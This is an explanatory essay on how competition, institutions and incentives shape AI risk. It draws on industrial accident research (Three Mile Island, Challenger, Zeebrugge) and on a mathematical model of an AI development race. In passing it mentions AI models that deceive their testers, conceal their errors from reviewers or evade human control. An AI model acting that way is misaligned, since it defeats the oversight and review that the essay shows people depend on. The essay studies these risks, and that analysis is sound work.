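# Systemic factors in AI risk: how competition, institutions and incentives shape the safety of deployed systems

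## What the argument claims

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes or enables harm on a vast scale, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Most technical research on that risk examines AI models themselves, on questions such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon, how often it makes serious mistakes, and whether it deceives its testers. Another line of argument holds that the danger also depends on how AI companies compete, what they reward their staff for doing, and whether regulators and courts are strong enough to restrain them. Sociologists and engineers who studied industrial accidents in the 1980s worked out many of the underlying ideas, and since 2013 theorists have modelled AI development as a race. The debate centres on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time.

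### Models, deployed systems and what surrounds them

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews definitions in academic papers, laws and standards and finds them inconsistent, especially about where a model ends and a system begins. It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture (the pattern of calculation that uses those numbers). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under this definition, a filter that blocks dangerous answers is outside the model. The distinction can matter in court. In China's AlienChat case, a court convicted an application's developers of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because parts of the application had led the model to produce the obscene output.

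Some accident researchers think that even the whole of the software is too small a unit to study. In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of a model's performance), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) count approval processes, procurement and people's incentives as parts of an "AI system". But if incentives are part of the system, the claim that safety depends on the system is almost true by definition, and no evidence could count against it.

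A deployed system is a model in use, together with its software, safeguards, operators, users and owners. A systemic factor is a feature of the organisation, market or institutions around a model that changes how likely the model is to cause harm, such as a release deadline or a law that makes developers pay for damage. A model property is something true of the model itself, such as its capabilities, error rate or tendency to deceive. As a rough test, copying the model's parameters to a different company would also copy the model properties, but not systemic factors such as the original company's deadline and reviewers.

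A single harm can have both systemic causes and causes in the model itself, since systemic factors often affect the model's properties. A developer that cuts safety training short because a competitor is about to release ends up with a worse model, and anyone who tests it will find the fault in the model.

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "safety". The international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, as *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) reports it, defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, which is hard to judge for a model not yet in use. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the traditional approach "downstream", as when engineers assess a self-driving car on given roads at given speeds. Researchers who study frontier models mostly work "upstream", asking whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, whatever its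 eventual use.

### Three separate claims

People who say that AI risk is systemic may mean any of three things:

1. Systemic factors make it likelier that someone builds or releases a dangerous model (the release claim).
2. A catastrophe is possible even if every model behaves as its developer specified (the no-fault claim).
3. Changing the system would reduce risk more than improving the models would (the leverage claim).

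The release claim only explains why a company would train or ship a dangerous model, so someone who thinks all the danger lies in the model itself can accept it. The best evidence for the claim would be a comparison of similar developers with similar models, showing that those under more pressure tested less or released earlier. Internal records showing that a manager shortened a test because of a rival's launch date would also support it. Public statements are weaker evidence, since companies have reasons to describe their own motives favorably. The claim would be weaker if developers often held models back while close rivals were free to release, or if customers punished carelessness enough for competition to reward caution.

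The no-fault claim is based on a finding from safety engineering that accidents happen in systems where no component has failed. Kroll and colleagues call safety "emergent", meaning that it comes from the interactions among components. They regard good results on tests of individual components as necessary, but not enough to establish that a system is safe. One of their cases is a model that helped to allocate care to high-risk patients. Its developers used each patient's healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs even though it was predicting costs, as its developers had intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, give a larger-scale example from the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's interlocking railway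 timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to bring on the war, even though the trains ran as intended. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

Neither case amounts to an AI catastrophe. Showing that a catastrophe is possible takes only one sound mechanism, and a list of past accidents is not enough to estimate its probability. Kroll and colleagues do not draw the catastrophic conclusion themselves. They reject questions of risk "from AI" and think that talk of hypothetical future inventions distracts from how harm arises in real systems.

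The words "as its developer specified" are also open to dispute. A critic can say that any specification that permits a catastrophe was a bad one, and that a well-designed model would have refused. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor respond in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, that the model often lacks the information to recognize misuse. A phishing email lures its reader to a malicious web page, but its text is that of an ordinary email. The model never sees the page, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails at all. This answer seems weaker for a model that works as an agent and can open the page itself.

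The leverage claim is the most ambitious and the hardest to test, because it compares two kinds of effort. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that where a situation pushes people towards risky action, a focus on structure is "often the most, and sometimes the only, effective policy direction". This claim does not follow from the release claim or the no-fault claim. Competition could be the main reason dangerous models reach the public and still be almost impossible to change, in which case money spent on better models would do more good. To settle the question, researchers would want to compare the same model under different safeguards, and different models under the same safeguards, counting the harm each time and estimating what each improvement cost.

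There may be no general answer. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements against either do not help. Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* reaches a similar conclusion about structural risk, which arises from the incentives and environment people act in and would largely remain if one actor behaved differently. They argue that it makes little sense to ask what share of all AI risk is structural, because one can examine any risk for the incentives behind it. It is more useful to ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a given risk, compared with other measures.

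### A risk equation and two firms

The simplest formula for risk multiplies the probability of a harmful event by its severity. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use a finer one:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

In the equation risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability, hazard means how severe and how common a source of danger is. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or other systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. The owner of a chemical plant can switch to milder chemicals (less hazard), build far from any town (less exposure) or give workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). The equation is notional, because the multiplication sign means only that the factors interact, and nobody has units for them. Hendrycks and Mazeika also give a version that divides the product by people's ability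 to cope afterwards. If humans lost control of a powerful AI system, that ability might be zero, and the risk would then have no upper limit.

The equation has no term for the organisation that runs the model. Hendrycks and Mazeika list safety culture and competitive pressure among the systemic factors, and they hold that work on system-level risks can lower all three of its terms. *The Missing Variable* (2025) instead adds a separate socio-technical variable to a traditional expression for risk.

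The surroundings in which a model is used can matter a lot for safety. Suppose two firms use a model that makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. Firm A has time to review the model's work, but Firm B is under a deadline.

| Invented figures | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per day | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Dangerous errors per day | 1 | 10 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 99% | 50% |
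| Uncaught errors per day | 0.01 | 5 |
| Uncaught errors per day with a model ten times as reliable | 0.001 | 0.5 |

Firm A lets one dangerous error through every hundred days, and Firm B lets through five a day. Both use the same model, but Firm B's rate is 500 times higher because it runs 10 times as many tasks and its review misses 50 times as large a share of errors (50%, compared with 1% at Firm A).

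The model still matters a good deal, since one ten times as reliable would cut the number of errors each firm lets through by 90%. Even so, Firm B with the better model would let through fifty times as many errors as Firm A with the worse one. To match Firm A's original record, Firm B would need either a model that errs once in 5 million tasks, with review unchanged, or reviewers who catch 99.9% of errors, with the model and task volume unchanged. The leverage claim depends on which of these is cheaper, or achievable at all, and only evidence can settle that.

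The arithmetic also holds only if the numbers stay fixed. If Firm B's managers respond to a better model by giving it ten times as many tasks, the gain disappears. If the model tends to conceal its errors, Firm A's 99% depends on the model as well as on the reviewers. The table omits vulnerability, so a mistake in a draft memo counts the same as one in a hospital's dosing software.

### Why a firm might choose haste

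The prisoner's dilemma, from game theory, shows how two firms can both end up like Firm B although neither wants to. Suppose each must choose whether to take care or hurry, and they cannot make a binding agreement. If both take care, each gets a benefit of 3, in invented units. If both hurry, each gets only 1, because the added danger cancels most of the gain. If only one hurries, it takes the market and gets 4, while the careful firm gets 0. Each firm therefore does better by hurrying, whether its rival is careful (4 instead of 3) or hurries (1 instead of 0). So both hurry and get 1, when both could have had 3. Writers on AI use the term "race dynamics" for situations like this, in which each competitor gains by moving faster or taking less care, although all would prefer that everyone took more care. It is less certain that real developers face such payoffs. If a disaster would ruin the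 hasty firm too, its benefit might drop from 4 to below 3. Each firm would then do best to take care if it expected the other to do the same, and the firms would mainly need reasons to trust each other.

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who had no part in it, such as smoke from a factory. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer earns $10 million by skipping a month of tests. This adds $50 million of expected harm, of which the developer would bear $2 million through lawsuits and lost customers. The developer still comes out $8 million ahead. The remaining $48 million of harm is the hazard externality, the part of the danger created by one developer's speed that falls on others. An agreement among developers could end a prisoner's dilemma without removing the externality, because the pace that suits all of them may still be too dangerous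 for the public.

### Two other meanings of "systemic risk"

Firm B's hurried review is a systemic factor, but not a "systemic risk" in either sense regulators have given that phrase.

The older sense of "systemic risk" comes from finance. After the financial crisis that began in 2007, staff of the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board defined it in *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). In this sense, a systemic risk is a risk of disruption to financial services that stems from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously hurt the wider economy. Externalities are fundamental to the definition, because each bank has reason to manage its own balance of risk and return but not necessarily the effect of its risk-taking on the whole system. The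 guidance assesses a bank's systemic importance by its size, whether others could replace its services, and its links to the rest of the system.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, defines "systemic risk" differently. Article 3 limits the term to risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to spread at scale to products that others build on the models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and it puts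 extra duties on the providers of models with systemic risk.

In finance, systemic risk is about connections between institutions, while the Act starts from what a single model can do. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) criticise the Act's approach in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They argue that less advanced models can also do widespread damage, and that a model can drop out of the category when newer ones overtake it, even though its risks have not changed. The contrast with finance is only partial, because Recital 110 in the Act's explanatory preamble lists release strategies and conditions of misuse among the influences on systemic risk.

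Many researchers have followed the Act's usage. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) adopted its definition, took it to mean large-scale risks to society, and sorted the risks in 86 academic papers into 13 categories. These include loss of control, environmental damage, discrimination and harm to animals. A risk counts as systemic because of its scale, whether it began with a fault in a model or with pressure to meet a deadline.

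## Accident research before AI: how organisations produce disasters, 1979 to 2004

Accident researchers traced disasters to the way organisations work. Some argued that ordinary cost pressure can erode safety even when everyone involved behaves sensibly. The researchers disagreed about, among other things, whether pressure is needed to explain the worst accidents.

### Three Mile Island and the "normal accident"

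On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost much of its cooling water, and over half of its core melted. It started with a minor fault:

1. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, probably because water had leaked into an air line that controlled some valves. The turbine shut down automatically, and heat built up in the reactor.
2. Emergency pumps started, but no water got through, because two valves on their pipes were closed. Someone had probably forgotten to reopen them after a test two days earlier.
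3. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let out steam, as it should have, and the reactor shut itself down. The valve should then have closed. It stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.
4. A light in the control room told the operators that the valve had shut. In fact the light showed only that a signal to close had gone to the valve, whatever the valve then did.
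5. Other emergency pumps began forcing water into the reactor. Meanwhile, water in the core was boiling, and the steam pushed liquid into the pressuriser, a tank that regulates pressure. The operators saw the level in the tank rise and concluded that the reactor had too much water. They cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and much of the core was left dry.

The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission* (1979), the official inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident, found that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the emergency cooling pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open. But their training had taught them to fear an overfull pressuriser. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators had no way to silence the trivial ones. Almost all the radioactive iodine stayed inside the plant.

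In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that better training or equipment could not have ruled out such an accident. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) developed the argument around two properties of systems. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that processes run fast and in a fixed order, with little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone understands it. The steam generators at Three Mile Island, for example, could boil dry in two or three minutes, while some other manufacturers' designs allowed 15 or 30.

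A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. Perrow's later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, gives a dam as an example of tight coupling without complexity, because when it fails, nobody can stop the flood, but everyone understands what has happened. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so sooner or later several small failures will combine in a way that nobody foresaw and get past the safeguards. Perrow calls the result a normal accident, or system accident. Such accidents are "normal" because they are built into the system, though they may be rare.

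Training cannot cover every case because the parts of a plant can combine in too many ways. One operator testified that the plant had one or two thousand valves. Even 1,000 valves make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, without counting pumps, gauges and people. According to Perrow, the industry trained its operators only for accidents that the designers had anticipated, which generally had one main cause. Each added safety device is one more part that can interact with the rest, so adding them does not solve the problem. Perrow therefore wanted society to abandon, shrink or redesign the systems that could kill hundreds of people at once.

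Perrow's theory gives good support to the no-fault claim, that catastrophe is possible even when every part behaves as specified, although several parts did fail at Three Mile Island. It gives much less support to blaming competition. Perrow writes that in the purest kind of system accident there are no production pressures, and nobody did anything seriously wrong. Production pressure still multiplies the small failures that might combine, and it helps to explain the far more common accidents in which a single component fails and better care would have prevented it. Perrow puts the most famous disasters of the 1980s among the avoidable ones, including the gas leak at Bhopal in India, the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

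### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing the seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, were supposed to seal a small gap. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the contract.

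The joint's designers had assumed that hot gas would not damage the rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned away part of one. As more cases followed, engineers at Thiokol and Marshall found an explanation for each, calculated that a ring could lose more rubber than the damaged ones had and still seal, and relied on the second ring as a backup. In January 1985, after the coldest launch up to then, they found soot behind a first ring. On a flight that April, gas got past a first ring and damaged the second. NASA then put a formal constraint on further launches, but waived it for each flight that followed.

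Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, reconstructed these decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called the pattern the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a warning sign as normal because earlier occurrences did no harm. Damage that would have stopped the programme in 1981 was considered within the range of past experience by 1985, because each acceptance set the standard for the next.

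Challenger was destroyed on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The 24 safe flights before it were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If a flaw destroyed one shuttle in every 25 launches on average, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be (24/25)^24, or about 38%, so an organisation could easily get that far and believe it had proved the design.

On the evening before the launch, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers told NASA in a teleconference that it should not launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA's booster managers objected that a ring had also let gas past on a flight at 75°F. NASA officials told investigators a few weeks later that the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* (1986). Thiokol asked for a break to confer in private. Its head of engineering,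 Robert Lund, had opposed the launch, but a senior colleague told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. According to the Online Ethics Center, Lund reversed himself under pressure from both NASA and Thiokol's management. Thiokol then approved the launch over its engineers' objections.

The engineers who opposed launching Challenger had a stronger case than they managed to present the night before the launch. The discussion focused on flights with O-ring damage, and among those alone, temperature seemed to make little difference. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) also included the undamaged flights. O-rings had been damaged on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

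The people who gave the final order to launch did not know that Thiokol had first advised against it, or that its engineers still objected. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts. William Lucas, the head of Marshall, told the Commission that the "reporting chain" had not required him to pass the concerns on.

NASA was under heavy pressure to fly often. It was working towards 24 flights a year and had managed nine in 1985. The obvious explanation for the Challenger accident is that managers knew the danger and took the risk to keep the schedule. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, reports that the Commission reached a similar conclusion, that managers at Marshall and Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and had failed to prevent a predictable accident.

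Vaughan disagreed. She argued that the managers mostly followed NASA's rules, and that the schedule had affected decisions earlier and less visibly, by shaping what everyone regarded as a reasonable risk. The schedule also changed the burden of proof. Engineers normally had to show that a shuttle was safe to fly, but Lund testified that on that night they were trying to prove that it was not.

Replacing the managers could solve the problem if a few of them had hidden a danger they understood, but not if they had learned to see the danger as ordinary, because their successors would learn the same thing. Neither reading fits all the evidence. The Commission found that NASA played down the joint problems in briefings as they grew worse, which is hard to reconcile with Vaughan's account. But Thiokol's engineers had themselves supported the earlier flights with damaged rings, which does not fit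 a story of reckless managers overruling wise engineers.

### Drift towards the boundary

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, thought that what happened at NASA was typical. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three edges. Beyond the first, the work costs so much that the company fails; beyond the second, the workload is more than people will accept; and beyond the third, the work is unsafe.

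Managers push work away from the first edge by demanding efficiency, and staff push it away from the second by looking for easier methods. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of molecules in a gas, and they tend to keep the ones that save money or effort. Over time, both pressures move the whole operation towards the unsafe edge.

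They may get no warning on the way, because a well-designed plant has several layers of defence and losing one usually has no visible effect. Suppose a plant has three independent checks, each of which misses one dangerous error in 100. Together they miss one in a million. If staff quietly stop doing two of them, the remaining check misses one in 100, which is 10,000 times worse. Yet if a dangerous error occurs once a month, the plant will still run for about eight years on average before an accident. Each person who skips a check can reasonably think that the other two are still being done.

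Rasmussen's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the ship carried more passengers than allowed. Operations managers had moved the ship to a port whose berth did not suit it, changed the docking procedure and put the crew under time pressure. These people worked in different departments and companies, each trying to keep costs down in their own area, and none of them could see how their decisions combined. One crew member's lapse was then enough to sink the ship, and Rasmussen argues that if this lapse had not done so, another probably would have.

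Competition is near the centre of this model, but not of Perrow's. Rasmussen says that commercial success in a competitive market depends on working at the fringes of accepted practice, and that inquiries into Bhopal, Chernobyl, Zeebrugge and the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England all revealed the same migration. The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl had no commercial rivals, which suggests that any strong demand for output is enough to cause the migration, and that removing competition would not by itself stop it.

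The evidence is also limited because, as Perrow noted of accident investigations generally, nobody investigates the plants where the same conditions existed and no accident followed. Thousands of companies cut costs and overload their staff. Rasmussen's cases are good evidence that the mechanism is real, but we cannot use them to estimate how often it ends in disaster.

The model implies that wider safety margins may not last, because people adapt to them, as drivers did to anti-lock brakes. A campaign for better safety culture (the shared attitudes and habits that shape how an organisation treats warnings and hazards) counters the drift only while it is kept up. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary visible, so that people know when they are near it, and to let them practise recovering, though this assumes somebody knows where the boundary is. He also warned that technology was changing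 faster than management, and management faster than law. American regulators typically needed six to ten years to write a detailed safety rule.

### Safety as a control problem

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the engineer Nancy Leveson extended Rasmussen's work to the design of technology as well as its operation. She treats safety as a control problem. Every hazardous process has limits it must stay within, which she calls safety constraints, and an accident happens when nothing enforces them. The control structure is the set of layers, from regulator to operator, meant to enforce these constraints through people, rules and feedback. In the United States, Congress passes laws, agencies turn them into regulations, companies turn those into policies and budgets, and managers turn the policies into working instructions. Information also has to travel back up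 through test results, incident reports, audits and whistleblowers.

Her example of an accident without a broken part comes from a chemical plant in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water. The programmers' instructions were to have the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if anything went wrong in the plant. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox when the computer had just added catalyst and was only starting to increase the cooling water, so the computer sounded the alarm and held the water at a trickle. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. More reliable components would not have prevented the accident, because every component had worked as designed. The design lacked a constraint requiring the computer always to open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

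Leveson draws on systems theory for four things that any controller needs, whether a person, a computer or an agency. Three Mile Island shows how much can go wrong when a controller has only some of them.

| What a controller needs | At Three Mile Island |
|---|---|
| A goal | The operators concentrated on keeping the pressuriser from overfilling, when the greater danger was an uncovered core |
| The power to act | They had it: leaving the emergency pumps alone would have saved the core |
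| An accurate model of the process | They believed that a high level in the pressuriser meant plenty of water in the reactor |
| Information about its actual state | No gauge showed the water level in the core, and the valve light showed only the signal |

Control can break down in three broad ways. The controller may give the wrong command, often because its picture of the process is out of date. The command may be right, but nobody carries it out properly. Or the feedback may be late, wrong or missing.

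Having several controllers can also cause problems because each may assume that another is in charge. At one steelworks, a signal that showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments were each waiting for the other to fix it. The United States lost a Milstar military satellite in a launch that failed because of faulty data on a software tape. Nobody had tested the software with the tape used in the flight, and everyone assumed that somebody else had.

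Leveson's scheme can describe almost any accident, which is both a strength and a weakness. If an accident is by definition a failure to enforce constraints, no accident could count against the theory. She tested the scheme informally, on accidents whose outcomes were already known, and found more causes than the official reports had. That is a good reason to use it as a checklist, but the trials did not show whether it can also predict accidents. Engineers later applied the same kind of analysis to the companies that develop AI.

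### The case that organisations can manage it

From the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how some organisations ran dangerous, complicated technology and hardly ever had a disaster. They called these high-reliability organisations. Their best-known cases were US Navy aircraft carriers and civilian air traffic control.

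Aircraft carriers seem prone to normal accidents. Crews launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck, among fuel and weapons, and many sailors are very young and will soon leave for other posts. The researchers found constant training, deliberate overlap between jobs, and leaders who put safety ahead of the flying schedule when the two conflicted. Even a junior sailor who saw something wrong could stop a landing.

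They also found an answer to a dilemma that Perrow had thought might be unsolvable. Tight coupling calls for central control because there is no time for debate, but complexity calls for local discretion because only the people on the spot can make sense of a strange event. Carrier crews followed the ordinary chain of command in routine periods, but when the deck was busy, whoever knew most about a problem made the decisions, whatever their rank.

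Karl Weick, a psychologist who worked with Roberts, described the mindset behind this. Staff in such organisations dwell on failure, treat a small anomaly as a symptom of a larger problem, and distrust simple explanations. A shuttle programme that worked this way would have treated the scorched O-ring of 1981 as an emergency.

It is less clear how far these cases refute Perrow. He argues that air traffic control used to be more tightly coupled, until separation rules and narrow flight lanes spread the aircraft out. If he is right, it became safe through the kind of redesign he recommends. Neither the Navy nor an air traffic service has to compete for customers, so both could afford spare staff and constant drills, which a company close to Rasmussen's first edge may not be able to. The carrier studies are therefore good evidence that a high-reliability organisation can exist, but much weaker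 evidence that one would survive in a competitive market.

Political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). This history was a hard test for Perrow's theory because it should have favoured high-reliability theory. The United States had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, and its nuclear forces had money, discipline, backup systems and strong reasons to be careful.

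Sagan found a long series of close calls in the archives. One night during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and sent pilots running to their nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them from taking off. Each part of the incident was trivial, but together they meant that an alarm intended to protect the weapons nearly sent nuclear-armed aircraft into the air. Normal accident theory predicts this kind of interaction.

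Perrow reports that Sagan compared such incidents with what each theory would have predicted and found that high-reliability theory did poorly. Training often did not work. The organisations often failed to learn from accidents, or drew the wrong lessons, because the interests of particular groups, pressure for output and "macho" values took priority over safety. Sagan later argued that backup systems can do more harm than good. Leveson gives an independent example from NASA's flight tests of an experimental aircraft with duplicated control software, in which every software problem came from the part that managed the duplication.

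A defender of high reliability can fairly answer that none of Sagan's incidents ended in a detonation. The record does not settle whether the safeguards worked or the country was lucky, so the same incident can count as a near-disaster or a successful save. Sagan's result seems enough to refute the claim that good organisation makes hazardous technology safe, but it leaves open the weaker claim that good organisation makes it much safer. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, which argues for a systems approach to safety, finds fault with both camps and considers Perrow's side needlessly pessimistic about what people can do.

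### Was Three Mile Island a normal accident?

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins criticised Perrow's theory more directly in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999). He argued that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are too vague to tell which accidents those are, and that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects.

Perrow's own writings support part of this. In 1981 he wrote of parts that are "highly interactive, or 'tightly coupled'", as if the two were the same, but he later made them separate variables. He did once make a numerical prediction. American nuclear plants had had at least 16 serious accidents or near accidents, and he expected about 16 more in the next five years. Without a definition of "near accident", it is hard to say whether he was right. Perrow himself also narrowed the category by ruling out Challenger, Bhopal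 and Chernobyl, which left Three Mile Island as the leading case.

Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, argued that even this accident was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense. He argued that management failures, especially failures to pass on information, explain it as they explain many other disasters. He thought Perrow wanted to lift the blame from the operators, and pointed out that explaining the accident by management failures does this just as well.

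The official record contains much evidence for Hopkins's argument. In September 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there made the same mistake with the pumps, but avoided serious damage because the plant was running at only 9% of its power. One of the manufacturer's engineers warned in a memo that the same event at full power could well uncover the core. An engineer at another utility and an official at the nuclear regulator raised similar concerns. The Kemeny Commission found that neither the manufacturer nor the regulator alerted the other plants. It also found that, given the odds estimated in a government-sponsored study from 1974, one such accident should have been expected in the more than 400 reactor-years that US plants had operated.

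Several people had foreseen the accident, which makes it hard to call unforeseeable. Perrow knew about the memos but argued that warnings stand out only afterwards. Utilities were sending the regulator some 2,000 reports of significant events a year, and nobody had a workable system for analysing them. The manufacturer's staff had left the memo waiting for months, partly because some of the company's experts believed that its advice to run the pumps for longer was dangerous and might overfill the system. Perrow's argument is fair about how the warning looked in 1978, but it makes his theory harder to test, because almost any ignored warning could be excused in the same way.

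On the evidence, Hopkins better explains why the Three Mile Island accident happened, while Perrow better explains why it was hard to prevent the next one. After the accident, the manufacturer told operators to keep the pumps running, as its engineers had wanted all along. Perrow reports that several months later these instructions proved dangerous when operators at another plant followed them, and the experts went back to something close to the old ones.

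## The first mathematical model of an AI race, 2013

Rasmussen took competitive pressure as given and asked how it affects a company. Among AI developers, much of that pressure comes from other developers, so how careful each one wants to be depends on how careful it expects the others to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this dependence mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University published the eight-page report, and a journal version appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016.

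Armstrong and colleagues assume that skimping on precautions makes an AI disaster more likely, and they calculate how much rational competitors would skimp. Their model can show when competition would make dangerous releases more likely (the release claim). Because their report contains no data, it can't show whether real developers behave this way.

### The rules of the race

Several teams compete to build the first true AI, which they expect to be extremely powerful.

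1. Each of the n teams has a capability c, which stands for its skill and resources. Chance sets it somewhere between 0 and μ (the Greek letter mu), with every value equally likely.
2. Each team picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score finishes first and wins.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

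A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with caution. Going from no precautions to complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point. If μ is 10, differences in capability usually outweigh that point, but if μ is 0.1, a reckless team can beat a far more capable one.

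Enmity is how much worse a team considers a rival's victory than its own, divided by how much worse it considers a disaster than its own victory. A team that thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad as losing to a rival has an enmity of 0.1, regardless of how much it dislikes its rivals.

### When no team knows any capability

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The researchers thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

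All the teams are then in the same position, so suppose they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, there are two effects:

- **A better chance of winning.** The cut changes the result only if the team would otherwise have come second by less than ε. The probability of that is ε/μ, however many rivals there are. A win is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the expected gain is ε × es/μ.
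- **A riskier win.** The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so es/μ = 1/n. Since s cannot be more than 1, this gives

s = min(1, μ/(ne))

and the probability of disaster is 1 − s.

In these examples, μ = 1. Two bitter rivals (e = 1) choose a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. Five bitter rivals choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. For two mild rivals (e = 0.4), the fraction comes to 1.25, so they choose complete safety and there is no disaster.

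To see why the two bitter rivals end up at 0.5, suppose that both start at 0.9. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains 0.009 from the better chance of winning and loses only 0.005 from the added risk, so both teams cut. At 0.5 the gain has fallen to 0.005, which no longer exceeds the loss, so neither has a reason to cut further. Each now expects a payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed completely safe. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with a range of safety levels instead of two choices. The mild rivals don't face this dilemma under the same rules.

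### When every capability is public

Now suppose that every team knows every capability, and that the most capable team is ahead of the next by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, which makes winning worth less than s − Δ. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking can therefore pay only if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ/e.

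The leader chooses a safety level of min(1, Δ/e), where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between the teams. This is the highest level it can choose without tempting the second team to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses 0.3 if the enmity is 1 and 0.6 if the enmity is 0.5. Once its lead is as large as the enmity, it chooses complete safety.

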